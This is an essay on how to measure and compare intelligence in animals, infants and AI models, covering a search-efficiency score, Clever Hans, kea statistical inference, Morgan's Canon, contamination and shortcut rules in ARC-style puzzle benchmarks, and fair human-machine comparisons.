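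The worm's cells may well have something like the click. If each correct gene made a cell slightly healthier in barium, 100,000 cells could test all 2,700 genes individually in one 30-hour round (leaving aside how they would share the results). Or the worm may have inherited a general response to whatever barium does to its cells, such as disturbing their voltage, even if its ancestors never encountered barium. The worm would then do almost no searching. K is 21 in all these cases if the head takes 37 days and the baseline stays the same.

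### Would a marble score well?

Suppose we divide a ramp into 100 positions and a marble rolls down it one position at a time, reaching the bottom in 100 steps. A random walk that starts at the top, and can't leave by that end, needs 100², or 10,000, steps on average. The marble therefore has a K of 2, slightly above the corrected figure for the amoeba. If we divide the same ramp into 1,000 positions, the marble's K rises to 3, though the marble hasn't changed.

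Chis-Ciure and Levin have an answer to this, because they define intelligence as reaching a goal despite unforeseen obstacles and require the evaluation to reflect the system's own objectives. A small ridge would stop this marble, just as the rim stops a marble in a bowl. But the formula for K does not account for obstacles. For K to reflect this definition, it has to be calculated over many versions of the task, with obstacles the system could not have prepared for, and neither worked example does this.

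In an open dish, the amoeba is more like the marble than one might expect. *A Stochastic Description of Dictyostelium Chemotaxis* (Amselem, Theves and colleagues, 2012) describes the recorded motion of many cells in gradients of cyclic AMP as random movement plus a force. Only the force depended on the gradient, however steep it was. Simulations based on this description matched the speeds and directions of the whole population, though individual cells varied more than the simulated ones. *Navigation of Chemotactic Cells by Parallel Signaling to Pseudopod Persistence and Orientation* (Bosgraaf and Van Haastert, 2009) identifies a likely source of the steering. A shallow gradient slightly biases the direction in which the cell extends its pseudopods, and the cell's tendency to keep its course amplifies the effect up to fivefold.

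A fixed reflex can be enough to find the source. *Memoryless chemotaxis with discrete cues* (Knight, García-Galindo and colleagues, 2024) models a cell that has no memory and always heads in the direction from which the last molecule hit it. This works near the source. Beyond a certain distance, such cells drift away on average, because molecules are scarcer there and a cell that sets off the wrong way goes further before another molecule corrects its course. The reflex's success therefore depends on where the cell starts, and a K measured at one distance may not hold at another.

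Real amoebae can probably do more than this. Cochet-Escartin and colleagues mention experiments in which various types of cells found their way through mazes using gradients they made by depleting a chemical around them. A marble can't do that, but the difference would appear only in a K measured in a maze.

### What K can compare

K is most reliable when it compares systems on the same task. If one strain of amoeba takes 600 seconds to reach the food and a mutant takes 1,200, their K values differ by 0.3, whatever the motility or the size of the dish, because both strains have the same blind cost and it cancels out. The two times alone would therefore give the same comparison. The blind cost adds a zero point, which shows whether either strain does better than chance.

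When the tasks differ, the blind-search term doesn't cancel, and the choice of problem space can outweigh everything else. Chis-Ciure and Levin admit this. For a small circuit of 10,000 neurons, they ask whether a random walk should range over connection strengths, firing rates or whole sequences of signals, and they accept that each choice would change K. They argue that K at least forces researchers to state such choices openly. That is an advantage, and it makes it possible to recalculate their examples. But it doesn't support their hope of placing amoebae, flatworms and brains on a single axis. The flatworm's 21 and the amoeba's 2 differ mainly because a choice of ten genes has far more possible answers than a walk across a dish.

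The highest possible K also differs between tasks. An amoeba crawling at 10 micrometres a minute needs at least 600 seconds to reach food 100 micrometres away, so on the original motility figures its K can't exceed about 1.5, however well it searches. With its actual winding path, it achieves about nine tenths of that maximum. Reporting the highest possible K next to the measured one would help.

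Chis-Ciure and Levin expect the objection that living things obviously beat blind search, and reply that K turns this truism into something people can measure and refute. They are right about the amoeba, but for the flatworm, someone would first have to find out how many combinations of genes work and whether partly correct ones help.

K doesn't distinguish between kinds of intelligence. A reflex, a learned habit and a careful plan get the same K if they reach the goal with the same effort. A change in K can still be a clue to the kind, though. If a flatworm that has lost its tolerance needed only 10 days to grow a resistant head the second time, its K would rise by about 0.6, however many genes are involved. That rise would suggest that the worm had kept something from its first solution, which the original K of 21 can't show.

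## Finding out how a system succeeds

Test scores, like search efficiency, don't show how a system succeeded. Two children may both say that 7 × 8 is 56, one because she memorised it and the other because she can multiply. Only the second can work out 17 × 28. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, call this the many-to-one mapping problem, because many processes can produce the same behaviour. Researchers who don't know which process a system uses can report how often it succeeds, but not what kind of ability it has or what it will do when conditions change.

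### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse in Germany who answered questions by tapping a hoof. He seemed able to do sums, read, tell the time and recognise musical notes. Observers suspected a hoax, but Hans could perform even when his owner, Mr von Osten, was absent. As Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

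In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes a test of this conclusion. He arranged questions that nobody present could answer, for example by showing Hans a number on a card that only the horse could see. He alternated these with trials in which the questioner knew the answer, so that tiredness or strange surroundings could not explain the failures. To test addition, Pfungst and von Osten each whispered one number in Hans's ear, and neither man knew the other's number.

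| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Pfungst then put large blinders on Hans. The horse was right in 89% of trials when he could see the questioner, but in only two of 35 when he could only hear him. Pfungst got equally good answers without even thinking the question, which counted against von Osten's belief that Hans could hear questions spoken only inwardly. Hans needed to see small, unintentional signals from people to know when to stop tapping. Mitchell notes that the horse could still read Pfungst's face when Pfungst tried to suppress these signals.

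Hans's errors also help show how he succeeded. In one series where von Osten didn't know the numbers, Hans tapped too many times in every case, giving 14 for 8, 8 for 4, 9 for 7, 17 for 10 and 9 for 3. A horse that counted badly should sometimes stop too soon, whereas one that waits for a signal to stop will tend to go on too long when none comes. The pattern isn't perfect, since in a memory test Hans gave 5, 6, 4 and 6 for 8. But he clearly had an ability nobody had set out to test, and a description by kind would put him near zero for arithmetic and very high for reading people.

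### Success and signatures

Taylor and colleagues call the usual approach *success testing*, or judging an ability mainly by whether the system solves the problem. They recommend *signature testing*, in which researchers look for the errors, biases and limits that a particular process would produce. Hans's habit of tapping too many times is one such signature.

Success tests often include controls, but these usually exclude only one rival explanation. Researchers who have ruled out simple learning tend to conclude that the animal thinks as a person would, which Taylor and colleagues call the "not-A-then-B error". People made a similar mistake about the horse Clever Hans when they ruled out a hoax and concluded that he could think. A pattern of successes and failures across several conditions can exclude more explanations, if the rival processes would produce different behaviour in those conditions.

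### Six kea and two jars

In *Kea show three signatures of domain-general statistical inference*, Bastos and Taylor (2020) used this approach with six kea, parrots from New Zealand. An experimenter took one token from each of two transparent jars, hid one in each closed hand, and let the bird choose a hand. The bird could exchange a black token for food but got nothing for an orange one. Bastos and Taylor wanted to know whether the birds compared the proportions of black and orange tokens or used a simpler rule, such as choosing the jar with more black tokens or the one with fewer orange tokens.

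| Better jar (black : orange) | Other jar | Choice if the bird compares proportions | If it wants the most black | If it wants the fewest orange | Birds that preferred the better jar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 : 20 | 20 : 100 | Better jar | Better jar | Better jar | 3 of 6 |
| 20 : 4 | 20 : 100 | Better jar | No preference | Better jar | 4 of 6 |
| 57 : 63 | 3 : 63 | Better jar | Better jar | No preference | 6 of 6 |

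Bastos and Taylor looked at each bird's first 20 trials in each condition and counted a bird as having a preference if it chose correctly in at least 15, which a bird choosing at random would do about 2% of the time. Only the second and third conditions can distinguish between the three rules. Capuchin monkeys, unlike kea, chimpanzees and human infants, fail the third because they avoid the jar with the most orange tokens, or their equivalent.

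A second experiment tested whether the birds could take a physical obstacle into account. Each jar held 40 tokens of each colour, with a barrier halfway down. Above the barrier, one jar had 20 black and 4 orange tokens and the other had 20 of each. Only a bird that understood that the experimenter couldn't reach the tokens below the barrier had a reason to prefer the first jar, and all six birds preferred it. Five of the six also chose correctly when one jar had 20 of each colour above the barrier and the other had 4 black and 20 orange.

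In the third experiment, one experimenter looked into a jar with few black tokens and always picked a black one. The other looked away while drawing from a jar with mostly black tokens, and also always drew a black one. Both then drew from jars with 55 tokens of each colour. A bird that had noticed the first experimenter was choosing on purpose should now prefer that person's hand. Three birds did, with scores of 17, 17 and 15 out of 20, while the others scored 12, 11 and 10.

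The title's claim is true of the group but not of every bird. Only two birds, Bruce and Taz, reached 15 in every condition after the first, which was undiagnostic. The third experiment is also the weakest. During the test, the experimenter who picked on purpose always held a black token and the other held one only about half the time, so a bird could have learned within 20 trials whom to choose. Bastos and Taylor found no sign of improvement during those trials, but a small improvement would be hard to detect in so few. Their best evidence against learning is that the birds chose correctly on 26 of their 36 first trials, before they had received any reward in that condition.

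Experimenters can also give away the answer, as Hans's questioners did. Bastos and Taylor report in their *Addendum* (2020) that a token may have been visible between someone's fingers in 10 of the 432 trials that coders could check. Replacing or removing such trials hardly changed the results. They also ran a new control with 55 tokens of each colour in both jars, in which the experimenter always took a black token from one jar and an orange token from the other. A bird that could pick up cues from the experimenter would have beaten chance. The six birds scored between 8 and 13 out of 20, or 54% overall, well within the range expected by chance.

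### Can signatures remove the ambiguity?

In *Old ideas, new twist*, Sepehr Razavi doubts that signature testing can overcome the stronger version of the many-to-one problem. He also doubts that earlier researchers overlooked it, and thinks some of the better studies of whether apes understand other minds had already narrowed the possibilities in the same way. Pfungst's work supports this second point, since he compared patterns of error a century earlier.

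The kea results show why the first doubt is reasonable. Suppose a bird subtracts the number of orange tokens in each jar from the number of black ones and picks the jar with the larger result. In the first experiment, it would compare 80 with −80, then 16 with −80, then −6 with −60. Above the barriers, it would compare 16 with 0, and 0 with −16. It would choose the better jar every time without comparing any proportions.

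So the same data can nearly rule out one explanation without counting against another. If all six birds were only avoiding orange tokens, the chance that every one of them would score at least 15 in the third condition is 0.0207⁶, or about one in 13 billion. But if they were subtracting the number of orange tokens from the number of black ones, we would expect these scores. Another condition could show whether the birds subtract or compare proportions. With 10 black and 2 orange tokens in one jar and 60 black and 40 orange in the other, a bird that compares proportions should choose the first jar (83% to 60% black), and a bird that subtracts should choose the second (a difference of 20 to 8).

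Razavi is probably right that signatures can't fully remove the ambiguity, because nobody can list every process that might fit an experiment's results. But signatures can reduce it a great deal, and a researcher who names the processes ruled out so far lets others propose new ones. Bastos and Taylor themselves say it is unclear whether kea, apes and infants represent separate objects or continuous amounts.

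### Preferring the simpler explanation

Animal researchers have traditionally dealt with this ambiguity by following Morgan's Canon, a rule named after the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan. When several explanations of an animal's behaviour are plausible, they prefer the one that appeals to "lower" mental faculties. In practice, associative learning has become the default explanation, and researchers must rule it out before they credit an animal with reasoning.

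Clever Hans is an obvious reason for this kind of caution. Another is that people see minds too readily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* cites a 1944 experiment in which nearly everyone who watched a film of moving shapes described them in human terms, such as fighting or chasing. But the article also sets out several objections to the rule.

Elliott Sober, Simon Fitzpatrick and Irina Meketa (now Irina Mikhalevich) have argued that it is often unclear which faculties count as lower. The contrast might be between sensing and using concepts, unconscious and conscious processes, or associative and other learning. Sober and Fitzpatrick add that explanations can be simple in different ways. For example, Michael Tomasello and Josep Call pointed out that a single ability to understand other minds would explain many experiments with chimpanzees, whereas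 an explanation by learned rules needs a new rule for each experiment. The first explanation has fewer parts but a more sophisticated process. Sober thinks simplicity is a reason to believe something only given particular background assumptions, so it can't support a rule for all cases.

A better defence of the default is that associative learning is very common among animals, which makes it a good first guess for a new species. Meketa objects that this may be circular. If researchers attribute behaviour to association whenever it fits the data, association will look widespread partly because of that rule. The objection weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because some evidence for association comes from experiments designed to detect it directly.

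The philosopher Marta Halina makes a different objection in *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* (2022). In statistics, a null hypothesis attributes any difference to chance or other outside factors, and there are good reasons to require its rejection before claiming an effect. But an explanation by associative learning is a substantive claim about the cause of behaviour, so it needs evidence like any other.

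Halina's main example is a 2006 experiment by Amanda Seed and colleagues with rooks, which had to get food out of a tube without letting it fall into a trap. Seven of eight birds learned to do this with one tube design and then succeeded with a second. They could have done so by learning to avoid a black disc that marked the trap in both designs, so Seed's team built two more tubes with no useful visual cue in common. One rook, Guillem, solved both. The team tentatively suggested that he might have understood the causes involved.

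Halina argues that a powerful form of association could explain even Guillem's success. Rooks spend much of their youth handling objects, and could learn that solid things don't pass through each other and that unsupported things fall. A bird that had learned this could apply it to a tube it had never seen. The failure of the other six would then need explaining. Adding harder tubes would be a poor response, because a sufficiently flexible form of learning can explain almost any success. Halina concludes that researchers should stop treating association as the default explanation and look at errors and limits.

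### What to use instead of a default

A researcher can drop the default and still take into account which processes are common. Suppose that, before an experiment, a species is four times as likely to use association as causal reasoning on such problems, and that an animal would solve a new tube one time in ten using association and eight times in ten using causal reasoning. After one success, the odds change from 4 to 1 in favour of association to (4 × 0.1) to (1 × 0.8), or 2 to 1 in favour of causal reasoning. Someone who followed the default would still choose association because it *can* explain the success, even though an animal using it would be unlikely to succeed.

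Researchers can list several specific processes that might explain an animal's success, including forms of association, and estimate how plausible each is from the animal's relatives and experience. They can then choose tasks on which the processes would lead to different behaviour. The list should allow for combinations, since an animal may learn facts about causes by association and use another process to combine those facts. If two processes still fit the results, the researchers should report both.

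Mitchell uses a years-long dispute about infants as a model for how AI researchers can do this. In 2007, J. K. Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a wooden circle with eyes that tried to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Almost all the infants then reached for the helper. Further experiments made it unlikely that they merely liked upward movement, and Hamlin's team concluded that infants who can't yet talk prefer those who help others.

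In 2012, another group, led by Damian Scarf, noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top but never bounced in the scenes with the hinderer. The infants might have chosen the helper because they enjoyed the bouncing. Scarf's group made the circle bounce after the helping, after the hindering or after both. Infants who prefer helpers should choose the helper in every version, but infants who like bouncing should choose the hinderer in the second and have no preference in the third. The infants tended to choose the character whose scene included the bouncing, and they split evenly when both scenes did.

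Hamlin replied in 2015 with experiments suggesting that slight differences in Scarf's scenes had kept infants from seeing that the circle was trying to reach the top. In 2024, researchers in 37 laboratories repeated the original study with many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper. This is strong evidence against the original result, though it doesn't prove that infants never judge others by how they behave. It also suggests that a large test of whether infants choose the helper should have come before the three rounds of argument about why they do.

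### Altered alphabets and unintended rules

AI researchers have less excuse for skipping such tests, because they can give a program thousands of variations in an afternoon. A 2023 study found that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, matched or beat people on several tests of analogy. In one test, they had to work out what *pqrs* changes to if *abc* changes to *abd*. Mitchell and Martha Lewis then gave people and GPT models the same puzzles with altered alphabets. If *u* comes before *t*, for example, the answer changes from *pqrt* to *pqru*. Other versions replaced the letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. The models had evidently relied to some extent on the familiar alphabet, although this is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

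Another method is to ask for the rule as well as the answer. ConceptARC is a set of grid puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 but simpler, each built around one of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". GPT-4 did far worse than people on these puzzles in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023). In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave 480 of the puzzles to three newer models, with digits standing for colours, and compared the results with those of people who had seen the coloured grids. They judged whether each stated rule was the one the puzzle's designers intended.

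| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with the intended rule | Both, as a share of all puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 76% | 73% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 60% | 72% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 55% | 80% | 44% |
| People | 73% | 74–91% | 54–67% |

The results are usually summarized as the intended rule accompanying about 70% of models' correct answers and about 90% of people's. The human figure excludes the 19% of people's correct answers for which the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If none of those answers were based on the intended rule, the figure would be 74%, about the same as for the models. But only 7% of people's correct answers came with a rule that was clearly unintended or wrong, compared with 19% to 27% for the models.

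Some of the models' rules were *shortcuts*, which fit the examples for a reason unrelated to the intended concept. In a puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the digit for their colour, and removing the first two. In another, Claude identified the bottom shape in a stack as the one that filled the least of its surrounding rectangle, a rule that fails when the bottom shape is solid.

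A model's stated rule is weaker evidence of how it solved a puzzle than it may appear. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the model's grid in over 90% of cases, but a model could still produce the grid one way and describe another. When they ran 48 of the puzzles three times, each model's rules fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases, so a model may have several ways of solving one puzzle. The human participants saw colours, so they couldn't have used shortcuts based on digits, and nobody has tested whether they would use such shortcuts if they could.

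Changing the puzzle is more informative. In a later version of the paper, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits that stand for colours with symbols such as & and @, which shouldn't matter to a solver that has grasped the rule. GPT-5.2's score on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles fell from about 79% to 65%, averaged over two runs. Beger and colleagues attribute the drop to training on puzzles in the usual format, but unfamiliar rows of symbols might also be harder for a language model to read. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would help separate these explanations, since the digits would stay familiar.

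### Memorised answers and new puzzles

A model can also succeed because its training data contained the test questions, a problem known as *contamination*. Even without an exact copy, a model can piece together an answer from similar questions, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval". The child who has learned 7 × 8 by heart does something like this if she guesses 7 × 9 from it.

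The natural check for contamination is to write new questions. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) used a program to create 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts and reviewed them by hand. Eight models that anyone can download averaged 54% on the original puzzles, which have been public since 2023, and 31% on the new ones. Contamination could explain the gap, but the new puzzles may also be harder. The new counting tasks, for instance, require answers in a more complicated form. Testing people on both sets would show how much of the drop is due to difficulty.

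Each new puzzle has ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of grids right, solving all ten in 23% of puzzles and at least one in 93%. If its rule for each puzzle had worked on either every grid or none, it would have solved all ten in 63% of puzzles and none in the rest. If it had an independent 63% chance on every grid, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of puzzles and at least one in nearly all of them. Most likely, it often used a rule that worked for some grids and not others, which a single test grid per puzzle would have hidden.

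In *PotARCin* (September 2026), Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested whether models could use one rule in several ways. For each of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the model had to write a program for the rule, judge which examples followed it, make up a new example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to an input. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 63% and 89% of the ordinary puzzles. They passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of them, and on 1% to 8% of 50 new handmade puzzles.

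Much of such a drop can come from arithmetic. A system that passes each test 90% of the time, independently of the others, will pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Beger and colleagues therefore report this kind of baseline alongside their results. Stronger evidence is that models often gave answers that contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program, which suggests that they didn't apply one stored rule to all five tasks. However, most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, and the human check on the new puzzles established only that someone could solve the ordinary version. The study therefore can't show how consistent people or the strongest models of late 2026 would be.

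Researchers can also examine a machine's internal states. Mondorf and colleagues compared those of Qwen3.5-27B after it had read the examples for different puzzles. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, had more similar states than puzzles that shared a concept such as "inside and outside". In the middle of the network, a puzzle's state was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was still 72% when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. The states therefore reflect something more general than the look of a grid, but the model may not use that information to find the answer. To test whether it does, an experimenter could shift the internal state for a recolouring puzzle towards the states for removal puzzles and see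 whether the model starts deleting objects.

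## Giving unlike systems a fair test

Clever Hans got credit for arithmetic he couldn't do. Testers also miss abilities a system does have, because every test requires more than the ability it is meant to measure. An animal that has to find food under a cup after a delay needs memory, but it also has to see the cups, want the food and pay attention. If it fails at any of these, it will look forgetful.

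Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, points out that infants may know more than their behaviour suggests. Babies drop their favourite toys and seem astonished by peek-a-boo, as if they didn't know that things fall or that a hidden face still exists. But they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they apparently know about falling and may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well.

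### Dogs and the distracting container

*Object permanence* is the knowledge that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. The psychologist Jean Piaget tested children for it with a task called *invisible displacement*. The experimenter puts a toy in a small container, moves the container into one of several boxes, secretly leaves the toy there, then shows the child that the container is empty. Children search the right box from about the age of two. Dogs do well when they see the object itself go into a box, but they do much worse on this task.

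*Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) says that early researchers underestimated dogs, concluding that they lacked object permanence when the container was in fact distracting them. The history is more complicated. In the early 1990s, Sylvain Gagnon and François Doré reported that dogs passed, though not reliably. In 2004, Emma Collier-Baker and colleagues found that dogs succeeded when the empty container ended up next to the correct box and failed when it didn't. A habit of searching near the container could explain both the early passes and the later failures. In 2014, Corsin Müller and colleagues reported that using a container lowers dogs' scores even on visible tasks, where the dogs don't have to infer a hidden movement.

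The psychologist Thomas Zentall and his colleagues did not use the container. They put food in one of two boxes at the ends of a beam while the dog watched, and then turned the beam or led the dog around it.

| What happened next | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| The beam turned 180° | 34% |
| The beam turned 90° | 82% |
| The beam turned 90° behind a screen | 53% |
| The dog walked 180° around the beam | 81% |

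After a half turn of the boxes, the empty box was where the food had been hidden, and the dogs chose that box more often than chance would predict. After a quarter turn, neither box was in that place, and the dogs usually found the food. When a screen hid the turn, they only guessed, so they weren't smelling the food or reading the experimenter's face. But a dog could also succeed by associating one box with food and watching where that box goes, without any idea of the food inside.

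Other measures don't require the dog to search. In *Dogs' expectations about occlusion events* (2023), Völter, Tomašić and colleagues showed 14 dogs an animated ball that rolled behind a pole too thin to hide it. When the ball didn't come out, the dogs' pupils widened and they looked longer than when it did. A second experiment, with 17 dogs and a ball that vanished behind one wall and emerged from behind another without crossing the gap, gave similar results. In a third, 63 dogs watched real objects and explored the ball more after an impossible event. Zentall and Kristina Pattison add in *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (2016) that dogs look longer at an object that seems to have changed colour or size behind a screen.

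These methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is good evidence that dogs expect hidden objects to persist. It is weaker evidence that dogs can work out where an object went while hidden, and Völter and colleagues still call that question controversial.

### Sums split in the wrong places

Voudouris and colleagues compare the dogs with language models that did badly at arithmetic with large numbers. A language model reads text as *tokens*, chunks of one or more characters that it treats as single units. In 2024, Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse studied GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which split long numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left. The sum 1234567 + 87654 therefore reached the model as

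123 | 456 | 7 + 876 | 54

The last token of the first number holds only units, while the last token of the second holds tens and units. Adding commas to the numbers forced a different split:

1 | 234 | 567 + 87 | 654

With commas in the numbers, the columns of digits line up, and the models did much better. Commas don't give a model the ability to add, so the earlier errors must have come partly from the way the numbers were presented. The gap was smaller in more capable models, and the case is now mainly of historical interest.

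With both the dogs and the models, experimenters changed something that should make no difference to a system with the ability, and scores rose. Such a change is fair only if it doesn't give the answer away, so an experimenter can remove a distracting container but can't look at the right box.

### Senses and bodies

*In what sense are dogs special?*, a review of research on dogs and other animals, describes dogs that learned to respond differently to a repeated sound and a changing one, but failed to do the same with steady and pulsing lights. Someone who had tried only the lights would have concluded that dogs can't tell sameness from change. A tester can guard against this mistake by presenting the same problem to a second sense or by asking for a different response.

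The format of a test can also hide what a machine can do. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* notes that the models that did well on ARC puzzles by 2025 received the grids as rows of digits, and that no model did well with pictures. When Beger and colleagues gave models the pictures, the models produced far fewer correct answer grids but still stated the intended rule in many cases. Scoring only the grids would have underestimated their ability to abstract.

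A test that allows for a system's body can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may just be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence about chimpanzees and language than their failure to speak.

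### Motivation and missing answers

Cats can't taste sweetness, so a sugary reward that works well with dogs may make cats look less intelligent than they are. The simplest check on motivation is to mix in easy trials with the same reward. Before the beam experiment, the dogs watched food go into a box that then stayed still, and they found it on 94% of trials. Lack of interest therefore can't explain why they scored 34% after a half turn.

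The setting can also make an animal less willing to choose. In the object-choice task, a person points to one of several cups and the animal must pick it. Apes usually take this test from inside a cage, for the experimenter's safety, while dogs are usually in the open. Clark and Leavens (2019), in *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions*, put dogs in a child's playpen. In their first study, the dogs used the pointing as well as before but more often made no choice. In the second, which compared separate groups, the dogs in the playpen did no better than chance. Some of the dogs' apparent lead over apes on such tasks may therefore be due to the apes' cages, so the contrast between dogs' social and physical abilities is less certain.

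Researchers should also report trials without a choice separately. If an animal chooses in 12 of 20 trials and is right in 9, it is right in 75% of its choices but only 45% of its trials. The 75% is a better measure of how well the animal understands pointing, and the 45% of how often pointing will get it to the food. The same applies when a chatbot declines to answer some questions.

### Prior experience and the transparent cylinder

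In *The evolution of self-control* (2014), Evan MacLean and colleagues gave two tasks to 567 animals of 36 species, including elephants, apes, dogs, pigeons and sparrows. In one, an animal repeatedly found food in container A, then watched an experimenter move the food to container B and had to resist going back to A. In the other, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder, then had to do the same with a transparent one instead of reaching straight for the food it could see.

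A species' absolute brain size was the best predictor of its score, better than its brain size relative to its body. Among primates, species with more varied diets also scored higher, but the size of their social groups made no clear difference.

Later experiments raised doubts about what the tasks measure. Sarah Jelbert, Alex Taylor and Russell Gray (2016) trained some New Caledonian crows to follow food as a person's hand moved it. These crows were more likely to pass the container task than crows with unrelated training, so part of the difficulty was following a human hand. Jayden van Horik and colleagues (2018), in *Do detour tasks provide accurate assays of inhibitory control?*, raised pheasants under the same conditions and tested them with a transparent cylinder and a transparent barrier. Birds that had already encountered one obstacle did better on the other. Birds that were more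 persistent in a separate task made more failed attempts to get through the transparent surfaces, and a bird's results on the cylinder were a poor predictor of its results on the barrier.

A pheasant that pecks at the cylinder may therefore lack self-control, or it may be hungry, stubborn or new to transparent objects. The pheasant results don't overturn MacLean's correlation, because pheasants can differ from each other for other reasons than pigeons differ from apes. But the correlation could arise partly because animals with larger brains learn faster about transparent surfaces. A tester could check this by letting every animal practice with one transparent obstacle until it stops improving, then testing it with a different one.

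Upbringing affects animals' test results more generally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, captive great apes learn to point and use tools in ways that researchers don't see in wild apes of the same species. A score for "chimpanzees" therefore partly reflects the zoos or sanctuaries where the tested animals lived. With language models, the more common problem is that experience inflates the score because the test questions were in the training data.

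### Instructions, time and computing

Experimenters can't tell a crow what a task is about, so they use training trials. A language model does get instructions but may misinterpret them. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compares different ways of testing the same ability. For example, one can test whether a model knows grammar by asking it whether a sentence is grammatical, or by checking whether it assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a faulty one. The more demanding methods gave lower scores, and the gap was widest for small models. Comparisons between large and small models can therefore exaggerate the difference in ability.

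The tester can write several versions of the instructions in advance, try them all and report the range of scores. The tester can also include a few very easy questions in the same format. A model that gets these wrong has probably misunderstood what to do.

Testers can likewise vary the time or computing a system gets. OpenAI's o3 scored higher on ARC-AGI-1 with far more computing, so its lower score reflected limited computing as well as ability. If a system's score levels off as it gets more time or computing, something else is holding it back. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text, since thinking longer does little for a model that has misread the picture.

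### Matching the limits on people and machines

Firestone argues that researchers who compare people with machines should allow for the limits on each, as psychologists do with infants and chimpanzees. He uses "competence" for roughly what "capacity" means here. He describes three ways to make a comparison fairer, drawing most of his examples from image-recognition programs.

A fair test can give a machine a human limit. Changes to a picture of a cat that are too small for people to see can make a program call it a dog. A person's eyes blur fine detail that the program receives intact, so this mistake alone doesn't prove that programs see nothing like people do. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several programs and looked for changes that still fooled them. These changes also made the cat look more like a dog to people, and people who saw the picture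 only briefly tended to call it a dog.

Researchers can also test people under a machine's limits. Some programs confidently label a pattern of meaningless stripes "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "stripes". When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, the participants picked the program's answer more often than they would have by chance.

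A fair test sometimes needs different materials for different systems. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the piece shrinks past a certain point. Programs tested on the same pieces got worse gradually, which suggested that they recognise objects in a fundamentally different way. But the researchers had chosen the pieces by testing people. When Christina Funke and colleagues chose pieces by testing a program, the program's accuracy also dropped sharply.

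Some of these results are weaker evidence than others. People can agree with a program more often than chance and still disagree with it most of the time. Adding an artificial retina also changes the system being tested. Someone studying how people and programs interpret what they see may want to include the retina, but someone who plans to put the program in a car needs to know how it performs without one.

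If testers can always blame a failure on one more limit, no failure will count as evidence that a system lacks an ability. Firestone answers that some failures persist even when the test is fair. Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. All nine stayed at or near chance, although they easily learned other relations, such as whether two shapes touch. Poor eyesight couldn't explain the failure, and neither could the choice of labels, because people and programs had the same two. Firestone took the failure as a sign of a deep difference between people and the networks.

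That conclusion was reasonable in 2020 but too broad. In 2023, Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues found that some networks with more extensive earlier training learned the relation and applied it almost perfectly to unfamiliar kinds of images. The failure was limited to particular networks with a particular training history, and Firestone's checks had not ruled out prior experience as the cause.

A fair comparison also needs an accurate measure of human performance. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring animals or machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Researchers can avoid this by giving people the same test under the same conditions and using their actual scores, with mistakes counted.

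### Equal scores for unequal abilities

Researchers can compare two groups' scores directly only if the test has *measurement invariance*, which means that a score stands for the same ability in each group. Suppose two species have to remember which of two cups hides food, and an animal that has forgotten guesses and is right half the time. Species A remembers on 60% of trials. Species B remembers on 80%, but the set-up distracts it on a quarter of trials, and then it chooses at random. Both species choose the right cup on 80% of trials, even though B has the better memory.

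A: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%

B: 0.75 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) + 0.25 × 0.5 = 80%

The scores are equal, but B has the better memory. If B's score were 78%, a researcher would probably conclude that A's was better.

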